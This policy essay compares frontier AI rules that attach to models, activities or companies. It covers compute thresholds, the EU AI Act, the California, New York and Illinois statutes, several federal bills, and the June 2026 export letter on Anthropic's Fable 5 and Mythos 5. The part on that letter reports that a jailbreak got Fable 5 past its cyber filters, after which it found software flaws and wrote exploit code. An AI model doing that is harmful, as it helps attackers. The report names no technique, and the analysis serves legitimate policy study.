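# Should Frontier AI Rules Attach to Models or to Activities?

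## What does it mean to regulate a model rather than an activity?

Frontier AI regulation covers the most capable general-purpose AI models, the companies that build them and the people who use them. A rule can attach to a model itself, much as chemical weapons law attaches to nerve agents wherever they are found. It can instead attach to activities such as training, altering, publishing or running a model, or to the company that does these things. The choice determines who must comply, how the law treats altered copies, whether it can cover publication, and what an inspector must be able to see.

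The US restrictions on Claude Fable 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, are an example of regulating a model rather than an activity. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind US controls on sensitive goods and technology. The letter imposed a licence requirement on two models by name, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that access to all its other models would continue. The department lifted the restrictions by the end of the month, Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. California's main statute on frontier AI, SB 53, names no model. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who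 has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

If Anthropic had begun training an equally large successor the following week, the California act would have applied from the start of the training run, but the Commerce letter would not have applied until officials wrote another letter. If a rival had instead bought a copy of Fable 5, the purchase alone would not have made the rival a frontier developer in California, because it had trained nothing. An export control can still apply to an item after it changes hands, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this one covered re-export and transfers within a country as well as export. But the letter bound only Anthropic, so the rival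 would not have been bound until the government wrote to it as well.

### The life of a model

A model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights. The weights set the strength of the connections between the nodes of a neural network, and training adjusts them until the network performs well. Running the model also requires code, but anyone who copies the file gets the full result of the training without paying for it.

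In the first stage of training, called pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on narrower material or rewarding it for good answers. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

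A developer can use a finished model inside its own organisation before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Lawyers call this internal deployment, and outsiders know little about it. If the developer sells access, customers usually reach the model through a website or a programming interface (an API), while the weights stay on machines the developer controls. The developer can filter prompts and answers, watch for misuse, or switch the model off. On 12 June, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer because it could not serve foreign nationals.

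Once a developer posts a model's weights for download, anyone can run the model on their own hardware, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer cannot recall it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends risk analysis throughout development and after deployment. Before development, the analysis should concentrate on the design and training choices that nobody can revise after release. Monitoring after release is less effective because open-weight models are hard to trace once versions spread. Other people will fine-tune the weights, merge them with those of other models, or add software that lets the model use tools and carry out long tasks.

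A developer can also copy some of a model's capabilities without access to its weights, through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report also cites a reported cost of about $10,000, excluding the student's pre-training, for fine-tuning one DeepSeek model on the reasoning of another. Distillation cannot advance the frontier, because it needs a teacher that already exists, but it works on models available only through a paid service.

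All this makes "the model" harder to define than a canister of gas. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that the two models in the Commerce letter were, by Anthropic's own account, one underlying model with different safeguards. An official who writes a list of models therefore has to decide whether each entry refers to a set of weights, a product built on them, or a name.

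### Trigger, duty, addressee, sanction

Explosives law regulates both possession and use. Anyone who keeps dynamite in a garage without a licence commits an offence, even if they never take it out of the box. A quarry with properly licensed dynamite commits a different offence if it fires a charge without a blasting permit. The first offence depends on the object, since the owner could legally store bags of flour in the same way, while the second depends on the act, since the quarry could legally have left the same dynamite in its store.

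Any such rule has four parts. The trigger is the fact that makes the rule apply to someone. The duty is what that person must or must not do, the addressee is the person who owes the duty, and the sanction is the penalty for breaching it.

| Rule | Trigger | Duty | Addressee | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possession of explosives | Holding a listed explosive | Obtain a licence, store it safely | Any holder | Seizure, prosecution |
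| Blasting | Firing a charge | Obtain a permit, keep to its terms | The operator | Fine, loss of permit |
| Commerce letter, June 2026 | Two named models | Obtain a licence before exporting them or releasing them to foreign nationals | Anthropic | Civil and criminal penalties under export law |
| California SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish safety documents, report serious incidents | The developer | Civil penalties |

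A rule triggered by an object, such as a stick of dynamite or a model file, still governs conduct, because every rule imposes a duty on somebody. Under the Commerce letter, for example, Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 on its servers for years without any breach. The letter required a licence for "sending or taking" the model out of the country, or for its "release" to a foreign national, in the words quoted by Harvard Law Review.

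California's SB 53 combines the approaches in the opposite way. Training triggers the law, but some of its duties concern the model itself. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million, counting affiliates, must describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering. Because the law's requirements depend partly on revenue, it regulates by company as well as by activity and model.

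Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, separate what triggers a rule from what the rule requires. They describe a possible law that would apply to any developer that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and would govern the developer's whole operation, including how it vets staff and handles secret algorithms. Calling this "model regulation" would be misleading, because the model would only determine whether the developer is covered.

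Each type of rule is therefore named after its trigger. An object-based rule applies because a particular model, or a model with certain properties, exists, is in someone's possession or is transferred. An activity-based rule applies because someone does something, such as training, modifying, releasing or running a model. An entity-based rule applies because of what an organisation is. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who favour entity-based rules, give the example of a company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development.

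Rules on end uses are activity-based rules with a narrow trigger, the purpose for which someone runs a model. A law on automated hiring or lending applies to the employer or the bank regardless of which model it uses. A law can also license or forbid activities that are not uses in the ordinary sense, such as training a model or posting its weights online. The contrast often drawn in public debate between "regulating models" and "regulating uses" omits these activities.

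### Why training compute belongs to both sides

The most common trigger in frontier AI law is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", unless its provider shows otherwise, once the computation "used for its training" passes 10^25 operations. Training compute is a record of the work someone did to train the model, so nobody can measure it by examining the model itself, even though the Act's wording treats it as a property of the model.

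The two standard ways of estimating it show both faces. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the EU's Joint Research Centre, distinguishes a method based on hardware from one based on parameters (for most purposes, the weights). In their simplest forms they look like this:

- From the hardware: operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed actually achieved × seconds of running time.
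- From the model: operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data.

By the second formula, training an imaginary model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text would take 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 6 × 10^25 operations. That is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. A cluster of 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and achieving 40 per cent of that, would need about 87 days to do it. An investigator with access to the data centre could check the hardware figure against logs and electricity bills. With only a copy of the weights, an investigator could count the parameters but not the training tokens, which the file does not record, so even the estimate that starts from the model needs some evidence about the activity of training it.

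Whether a legislature means to regulate a model or an activity affects how it should count training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a run that fails and restarts from a saved checkpoint should count twice, and whether an experimental technique that adds nothing should count at all. All of those operations count if compute measures the developer's activity, but only those that shaped the final weights count if it describes the finished model. The EU leans towards a broad count. *Recital 111*, in the AI Act's preamble, includes computation across all "activities and methods" meant to improve the model before deployment. It gives the generation of synthetic training data as an example, so a model's legal class can depend on computation that another model performed.

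Legislators tolerate the ambiguity because it is useful. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock et al., 2024) points out that a developer can estimate compute before a run begins, so a duty can start before there is a model to inspect. After training, the figure stays with the model as a label. The weakness, according to the same paper, is that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on the question in 2023, found compute fairly easy to define, measure and verify, but they expected strict rules to invite creative accounting. They compared this to people splitting up bank transactions to stay under the $10,000 threshold at which a US bank must report them. I think developers would have more room to do this than bank customers, except that there are few very large clusters.

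### The case for each side

The argument for object-based rules is that the danger travels with the object. A thief who copies the weights of a model that can find and exploit software flaws acquires that ability in an afternoon, without the chips, staff or months of work that a rule on training would catch. Officials can list an object, so that everyone knows in advance what the law covers. They can also examine it, and seize it without proving what its holder intended. The power to seize is a large advantage with dangerous materials, because waiting for the harmful act may mean acting too late. That advantage may not carry over to files. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, with inventories and serial numbers to track. Seizing one copy of a file does nothing about the others. This objection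 is much weaker while a developer keeps the only copies under guard, as is the case for most of the strongest models today.

Activity-based rules start from the fact that a model harms nobody until someone runs it or releases it to people who will. An activity has an actor the law can name, a place an inspector can visit, and a purpose that distinguishes a security team testing its own network from a criminal attacking someone else's. The danger of a given set of weights also depends on the conditions in which they are run. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, performed better on many tasks when given more computing time per answer, with no change to its weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare drugs with banking: a pill does not usually become riskier because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, whereas a lapse at a bank can suddenly make a sound product dangerous. A model behind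 a paid service is closer to the bank, because its safety depends on filters and monitoring that the developer must maintain every day. The comparison weakens after an open-weight release, because the developer has no daily conduct left to supervise and the relevant activities are those of thousands of strangers whom no regulator can list.

Much therefore depends on what stage a model has reached, and on five practical tests: coverage, modified copies, publication, enforcement and cost. Coverage concerns who is subject to a rule and who is exempt despite having something equally dangerous. The small model o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. Modified copies raise the question of how much fine-tuning turns a regulated model into a new one, and who is responsible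 for it. Publishing a model can't be undone, so a rule that applies only afterwards has to deal with every copy already downloaded. Enforcement depends on what officials can see, and an undeclared training run is much harder to find than a product on sale. Cost includes who bears it. A rule on developers may fall on a handful of companies, while a 2025 Texas bill on high-stakes uses of AI could, on Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, have required a small business to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media.

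## What do current frontier AI laws and bills attach to?

Most frontier AI laws use a fact about a model, usually its training compute, to decide which developers they cover. They then regulate what those developers do, including how they test, what they publish, and how quickly they report accidents. By December 2026, the European Union and three US states had enacted laws of this kind. Congress had enacted none, but its members had proposed several bills, the newest of which would let federal officials block a model's release.

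*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), counts three states with frontier AI laws. The two better-known laws are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The third is Illinois SB 315, which Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists with them as a closely related statute in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill.

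In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required safeguards before training began and let the state sue over serious harm. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), later state bills shifted from liability towards transparency, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047.

| Law or bill | Trigger | Main duties | Addressee | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
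| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models (in force) | Placing on the EU market a model with high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents | The provider | Fine of up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or recall |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish safety documents, report incidents | The developer, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Up to $1 million per violation |
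| New York RAISE Act (enacted, applies from January 2027) | As in California | As in California, plus faster reports and ownership filings | As in California | Up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | As in California | As in New York, plus independent audits | As in California | Up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text (since revised) | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish reports; larger developers also need a safety framework and outside checks | The developer, in three tiers | Up to $1 million per violation per day; emergency orders |
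| MONITOR Act (introduced December 2026) | Releasing an advanced model | Obtain approval first | The developer | Refusal of approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Deploying a frontier model, internally or externally | Admit government testers, meet federal standards | The developer | Blocked release, civil penalties, liability |
| Anthropic's draft (circulated October 2026) | Status as a frontier developer | Undergo outside evaluation | The developer | Court order against a model |

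### Europe: capability, presumed from compute

The EU AI Act follows the pattern of product safety law. Its rules for general-purpose models bind the "provider", the company or person that places a model on the EU market, whether by selling access through an API or by posting the weights for download. Providers must generally document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use 10^23 operations as a rough minimum for a model to count as general-purpose.

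The EU AI Act places heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII that include benchmark results and the number of business users. Article 55 then requires the provider to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The test does not consider the provider's revenue, so a start-up and a large company with equally capable models owe the same basic duties.

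The EU AI Act places some duties on developers before release, although Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before its provider places it on the market. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the systemic-risk threshold, and a developer that has reserved the chips for a training run knows this long before the run ends. The Commission's guidelines treat the start of the main pre-training run as the start of the model's life and expect providers of systemic-risk models to assess risks from then on. A developer training a model for sale therefore has duties during training, while one that trains the same model purely for its own use may have none. Recital 97, in the preamble, limits that gap to models used for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not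 affect people's rights. A company that uses an unreleased model for its own AI research could plausibly argue that it meets those conditions.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by demanding documents, testing models itself and imposing fines. Article 93 also lets it ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Recall is a remedy from consumer product safety law, and for a model that stays on the provider's servers, it amounts to switching off access.

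### Three states, one template

The state laws apply to developers that train frontier models, even if they never sell them. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the three states' laws with a federal draft and finds that they share most of their definitions and duties. Large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, protect their weights, and decide whether to use a model internally. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state.

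The three states' laws differ mostly in degree. California allows 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file ownership information with a state agency and keep it current. Only Illinois requires them to hire independent auditors.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Legality would have depended on how dangerous the particular model was. The final amendments removed that ban and brought the act close to California's law. A developer in New York can now comply by disclosing and following its own procedures, whatever those procedures allow.

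ARI criticises the state laws for obliging developers to publish a framework without guaranteeing that the framework is adequate. This also matters for classification, because large developers write part of their own legal duty under SB 53, which makes it a violation for them to break their own frameworks. A company that promises to delay release until outside testers approve has a stricter duty than one that promises to consider their views. California's civil penalties also apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a model above 10^26 operations has duties under the act, but the act sets no fine for neglecting them.

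Supporters can reply that publication makes later regulation possible, because nobody can write a good standard without knowing what developers already do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs that a consensus is forming around safety frameworks, even though US federal politics has turned against regulation.

### The bills before Congress

The first version of the FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. The draft copied much of the state template and would have suspended for three years any state law that "specifically regulates" the development of an AI model, but not state laws on what happens after deployment. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that many laws do not fit clearly into one category. For example, a law on companion chatbots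 regulates a product on sale, but if it requires changes to how a developer trains the underlying model, a court might have to decide whether it specifically regulates development. Legislators therefore need to define an activity more precisely when they use it to override state law than when they use it to impose an ordinary reporting duty.

In July the two sponsors introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill now pending in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. It has three tiers, each of which carries the duties of those below it:

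- A **frontier developer** has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish transparency reports and report critical incidents.
- A **large frontier developer** also had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. It must publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government, and pay for an annual compliance audit.
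- A **very large frontier developer** had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also retain a licensed "independent verification organisation", which judges whether its precautions are good enough.

A hypothetical company has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, earned $600 million last year, and spent $900 million on AI development over three years. In California, it is a large developer and must publish a framework. The July bill would have put it in the lowest tier, with no framework or audit required, until it spent another $100 million. A company that had spent $12 billion on AI without ever training a model above the threshold would have been in no tier, because the bill tied duties to spending only for developers that had trained a large enough model.

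The bill would also give the Secretary of Commerce a power that no state in the template has. If the Secretary found in writing that a frontier model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could suspend or restrict its developer's work on it, including internal use. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes a provisional order lasting up to 45 days and a final order lasting 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand an expedited hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, ten times the bill's ordinary maximum.

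By December the politics had moved. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act keeps a power to block dangerous models but no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte is not formally among its sponsors, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, reported. It still sets no binding federal safety standards. Two newer proposals go further:

The **MONITOR Act**, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service, would create a licensing system under which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the checking. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. ARI describes the administration as regularly preventing releases on criteria it has not specified, so a statute would at least force it to write them down.

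The **SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against government standards before internal or external deployment. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and officials could limit the pace of development. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Jacobs called the draft "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of its measures would start 18 months after enactment, but the emergency power would apply almost immediately.

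Under a rule like MONITOR's, which requires approval before release, a developer could use a model for its own research for months, with access to its own networks, before needing approval. The SAFE draft would require the government to test the model before that internal use. Officials would then have to keep up with the company's internal schedule, which is much more work than reviewing a few launches a year.

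Senate negotiators were also working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

### Anthropic's draft and the power to say no

In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Like the July FRONTIER Act, it would have outside evaluators assess frontier developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk, and it would preempt state laws such as SB 53. The two bills differ mainly in who may stop a model and what proof they need.

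Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, collected objections to the draft. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that it did not tell the court to weigh the harm that could follow if no order were issued. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI objected that evaluators could certify themselves, without a licence, and would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, and the draft would override state laws, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

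Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the language on state laws was "not precise enough", said the company would revise it, and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. Hashim also says the draft has better provisions than the July bill on company security and the automation of AI research. There is a respectable case for going to court first, particularly for a company whose models the government had restricted by letter four months earlier. An official who can halt a product on a preliminary finding can also threaten a halt to extract other concessions.

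Still, requiring court approval in advance works better for slow dangers than for fast ones. ARI proposes a compromise in which an emergency order takes effect immediately but lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. The July FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would apply to similar parties and both rely on outside evaluation, yet one is far stricter than the other. A law's strength therefore depends less on what it attaches to than on its sanction and burden of proof.

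### A model at the door, conduct behind it

Where these laws and bills set a compute threshold, it applies to a model. Almost every duty they impose concerns conduct: testing, publishing, reporting, securing, or asking permission. None of these laws or bills makes it an offence merely to possess a frontier model, whereas possessing a nerve agent is an offence. If someone stole the weights of a covered model, the July FRONTIER Act would require the developer to report the theft as a critical safety incident, but it would place no duty on the thief for possessing the weights, leaving that to ordinary criminal law.

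The European rules depart from the pattern by classifying models by their capabilities as well as the compute used to train them. The upper tiers of the FRONTIER Act also depart from it, because their duties depend on a company's revenue. Under the SAFE draft's liability clause, the immediate trigger would be harm to a third party from model behavior the developer did not intend, rather than compute or revenue. A developer could therefore have to pay even if it had followed every procedure.

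Emergency orders are the clearest departure. A reporting rule covers every model above a threshold, whereas an emergency order requires an official to find that a particular model is too dangerous. Its trigger is therefore object-based, much like that of the export letter of June 2026, even though the order itself restricts activities. The July bill would also have made its procedure the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could not have used another statute to avoid the hearing and time limits.

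The weakness of such an order is that it binds only the developer. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's summary, the Secretary may restrict "a frontier developer's" development, deployment or internal use. This works while the developer has the only copy of the model. If a customer, a thief or a member of the public holds another copy, the order does not bind them, even though the finding that the model is dangerous applies equally to their copy. A possession rule would bind them, but it would require the state to police files on private computers.

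### What a capability trigger would change

Compute becomes a worse proxy for capability as developers learn to train more efficiently. Suppose a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations can find serious flaws in banking software, and two years later better methods produce the same ability with a quarter of the computation. The new model, trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, would be as dangerous but fall below every US threshold described above.

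The July FRONTIER Act would have made this problem hard to fix. It would have allowed the responsible official to "increase" the compute threshold by regulation and required that official to consider advances in efficiency, but it gave no power to lower the threshold. Congress would have had to pass another law to cover the more efficient model again. The European Commission may amend its threshold as technology changes and may designate a single model that falls below it. ARI proposes that a regulator review the compute threshold regularly and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities.

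A capability trigger would apply to a model of any size that can do some specified thing, such as give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, or break into a defended network without human guidance. It would exempt large models that lack the ability, and developers could no longer avoid the rule by training just under a compute threshold. A capability trigger would be more accurate than a compute threshold, but it would also work differently in at least four respects.

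Developers can estimate a training run's compute before it starts, but they can't test a model's capabilities until it is at least partly trained. A rule based only on capabilities therefore could not require safeguards at the start of a run unless it relied on forecasts of the resulting model's capabilities.

If a law applies only to models with a dangerous ability, a developer that never tests for that ability may never learn that the law covers its model. Something else has to trigger the duty to test, and compute or spending is the obvious candidate. Otherwise, a careless developer would be better off than a careful one.

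Two laboratories can produce roughly the same estimate of a model's compute, but they may disagree about its abilities because one used better prompts, gave the model more tools, or let it work for longer. A law based on abilities would have to specify those test conditions and revise them as techniques improve. A model that passed in January might then fail in June with no change to its weights, and its existing users would need to know the legal consequences.

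Only someone who trains a model can push it over a compute threshold, but a customer might push it over a capability threshold without any training, by connecting it to hacking tools and giving it a lot of computing time. A capability rule that applied only to the original developer would make that developer responsible for other people's engineering, while a rule that applied to whoever creates the dangerous combination would cover many more people.

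These difficulties favour using the two kinds of trigger in sequence. A developer that crossed a compute or spending threshold would have to test its model, and the results would determine whether stricter duties applied. State laws already have large developers do something similar under thresholds they set themselves, as the July FRONTIER Act would have. Developers must choose the thresholds at which a capability could pose a catastrophic risk, assess each model against them, and use the results in deciding whether to deploy. ARI would keep the developers' frameworks but have the government set minimum standards for them, with thresholds stated in terms of "model behavior or evaluation results". The SAFE draft would also have the government set standards.

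Whoever sets the line must also decide whether to test a model with its safeguards on. Testing without them shows what is in the weights, which is what a thief would get, while testing with them shows how the product behaves for customers. A test of the weights would put Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the same legal class, but a test of the products might put them in different ones. The July FRONTIER Act is closer to a product test, since verifiers must judge whether "risk mitigation" is adequate for a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This approach gives developers a reason to build better safeguards, but the result holds only while those safeguards stay in place.

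## What happened when the United States controlled particular models?

The United States has twice applied export controls to AI models themselves. Officials never enforced the first, a January 2025 regulation that covered a whole class of model weights. The second, a Commerce Department letter of 12 June 2026, named two models from one company, and within hours no customer anywhere could use either.

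### A control on weights that nobody enforced

US export controls rely largely on a list of sensitive items. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives each item a code that helps determine which shipments need a licence. In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which tightened controls on advanced chips and created a code for model weights, 4E091 (Akin Gump, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*). The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, so BIS classified weights as technology, like blueprints and know-how, rather than as software.

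The code covered the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the figure California adopted later that year. It applied only to unpublished weights. The rule sorted countries into three tiers, and applications to export to the third, which included China, faced a presumption of denial, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). A developer would therefore have needed a licence, which it was unlikely to get, to send its weights to one company in Shanghai, but could have posted them online for anyone to download without one. BIS was following a long-standing principle that export law does not restrict published information, even though publication is the one transfer that nobody can reverse.

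The rule could also cover weights trained abroad on advanced chips that US law already controlled. A firm in Singapore might have needed an American licence to send its own model to a neighbouring country. An official deciding such a case would have needed evidence about the training, because the weights file doesn't record which chips produced it.

These controls were never tried in practice. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and told staff not to enforce it. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that a replacement would follow "in the future".

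The press release did not legally repeal the Diffusion Rule, and the formal repeal took another eighteen months. BIS sent a final rule to White House reviewers in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May, Congress's audit office, GAO, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the Diffusion Rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, and that the policy of not enforcing it was itself a rule that the Commerce Department had to submit to Congress. BIS published the rescission on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a regulation mostly about chips.

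A control on model weights, 4E091, was still in the regulations in June 2026, when the Commerce Department sought authority over a model. Most accounts of that month, including Harvard Law Review's, treat the control as if it had already been removed. It would have been little use to the department, because officials could hardly invoke a rule they had publicly disowned, and because it covered the transfer of weights, while the department wanted to stop people from using a model that stayed on its maker's servers.

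### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with filters meant to block help with cyberattacks, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way to prompt Fable 5 past its filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

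An official told Axios that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, as Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* recounts. The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 on Friday afternoon. According to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), it required Anthropic to obtain an individual licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the two models "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm whose client sued over the order.

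The document was an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for something that did not previously require one. Just Security explains that BIS had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They take effect immediately, without public comment. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. Ordinary licence applications also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments.

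Lutnick cited two powers. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The Commerce Department had never used it before, according to an export control expert in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The second, a regulation, lets BIS demand a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Neither power explains why ordinary users in a country like Canada should need a licence. Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to impose a worldwide requirement on these grounds that covers every foreign person regardless of country or use.

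### Why a limit on foreigners shut out everyone

The letter covered foreign nationals inside the United States through the doctrine of deemed exports. Under the Export Administration Regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons. For example, an aerospace company in Ohio that shows controlled drawings to a visiting Brazilian engineer has legally exported them to Brazil.

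An employer can comply with that rule because it knows whom it employs. It can apply for a licence for the engineer or assign someone else. Anthropic was serving the public, and it said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because it would have missed foreign nationals in the United States, such as a French student in Boston. Greenberg Traurig adds that many requests come from other companies' software, including autonomous agents that pass queries to whichever model they are set to use. Anthropic may see only an American company's account, not which employee is asking or from which country.

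The order also barred Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that these might include some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties for any mistake, so it turned both models off for everybody. One letter was enough, without any seizure or inspection, because the company controlled every copy, including those that customers reached through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

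The order stopped a service and left the weights where they were. If the fear was that a foreign intelligence agency would get hold of the model, the worst case was theft of the weights, and a licence requirement does not make theft harder.

### Was the order justified?

The letter cited diversion to foreign military intelligence as its legal ground but gave no account of what had prompted it. Rozenshtein reports a fuller explanation from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the administration had shown officials a jailbreak serious enough to enable the "operability of a cyber weapon". The administration had then asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, he said, and Anthropic had refused. Members of Congress later asked Kessler whether the order had followed a call from Amazon's chief executive. Kessler replied,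 "It wasn't based on a phone call," and said the government had made its own assessment of the risks.

Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was narrow, that it had surfaced only minor and already known flaws, and that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any developer. It said that requiring all developers to withdraw models over findings like this one would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic later tested eight other models on the single exploit from Amazon's report, and all eight produced it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its own smaller models. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also tested Fable 5 before release and approved its deployment.

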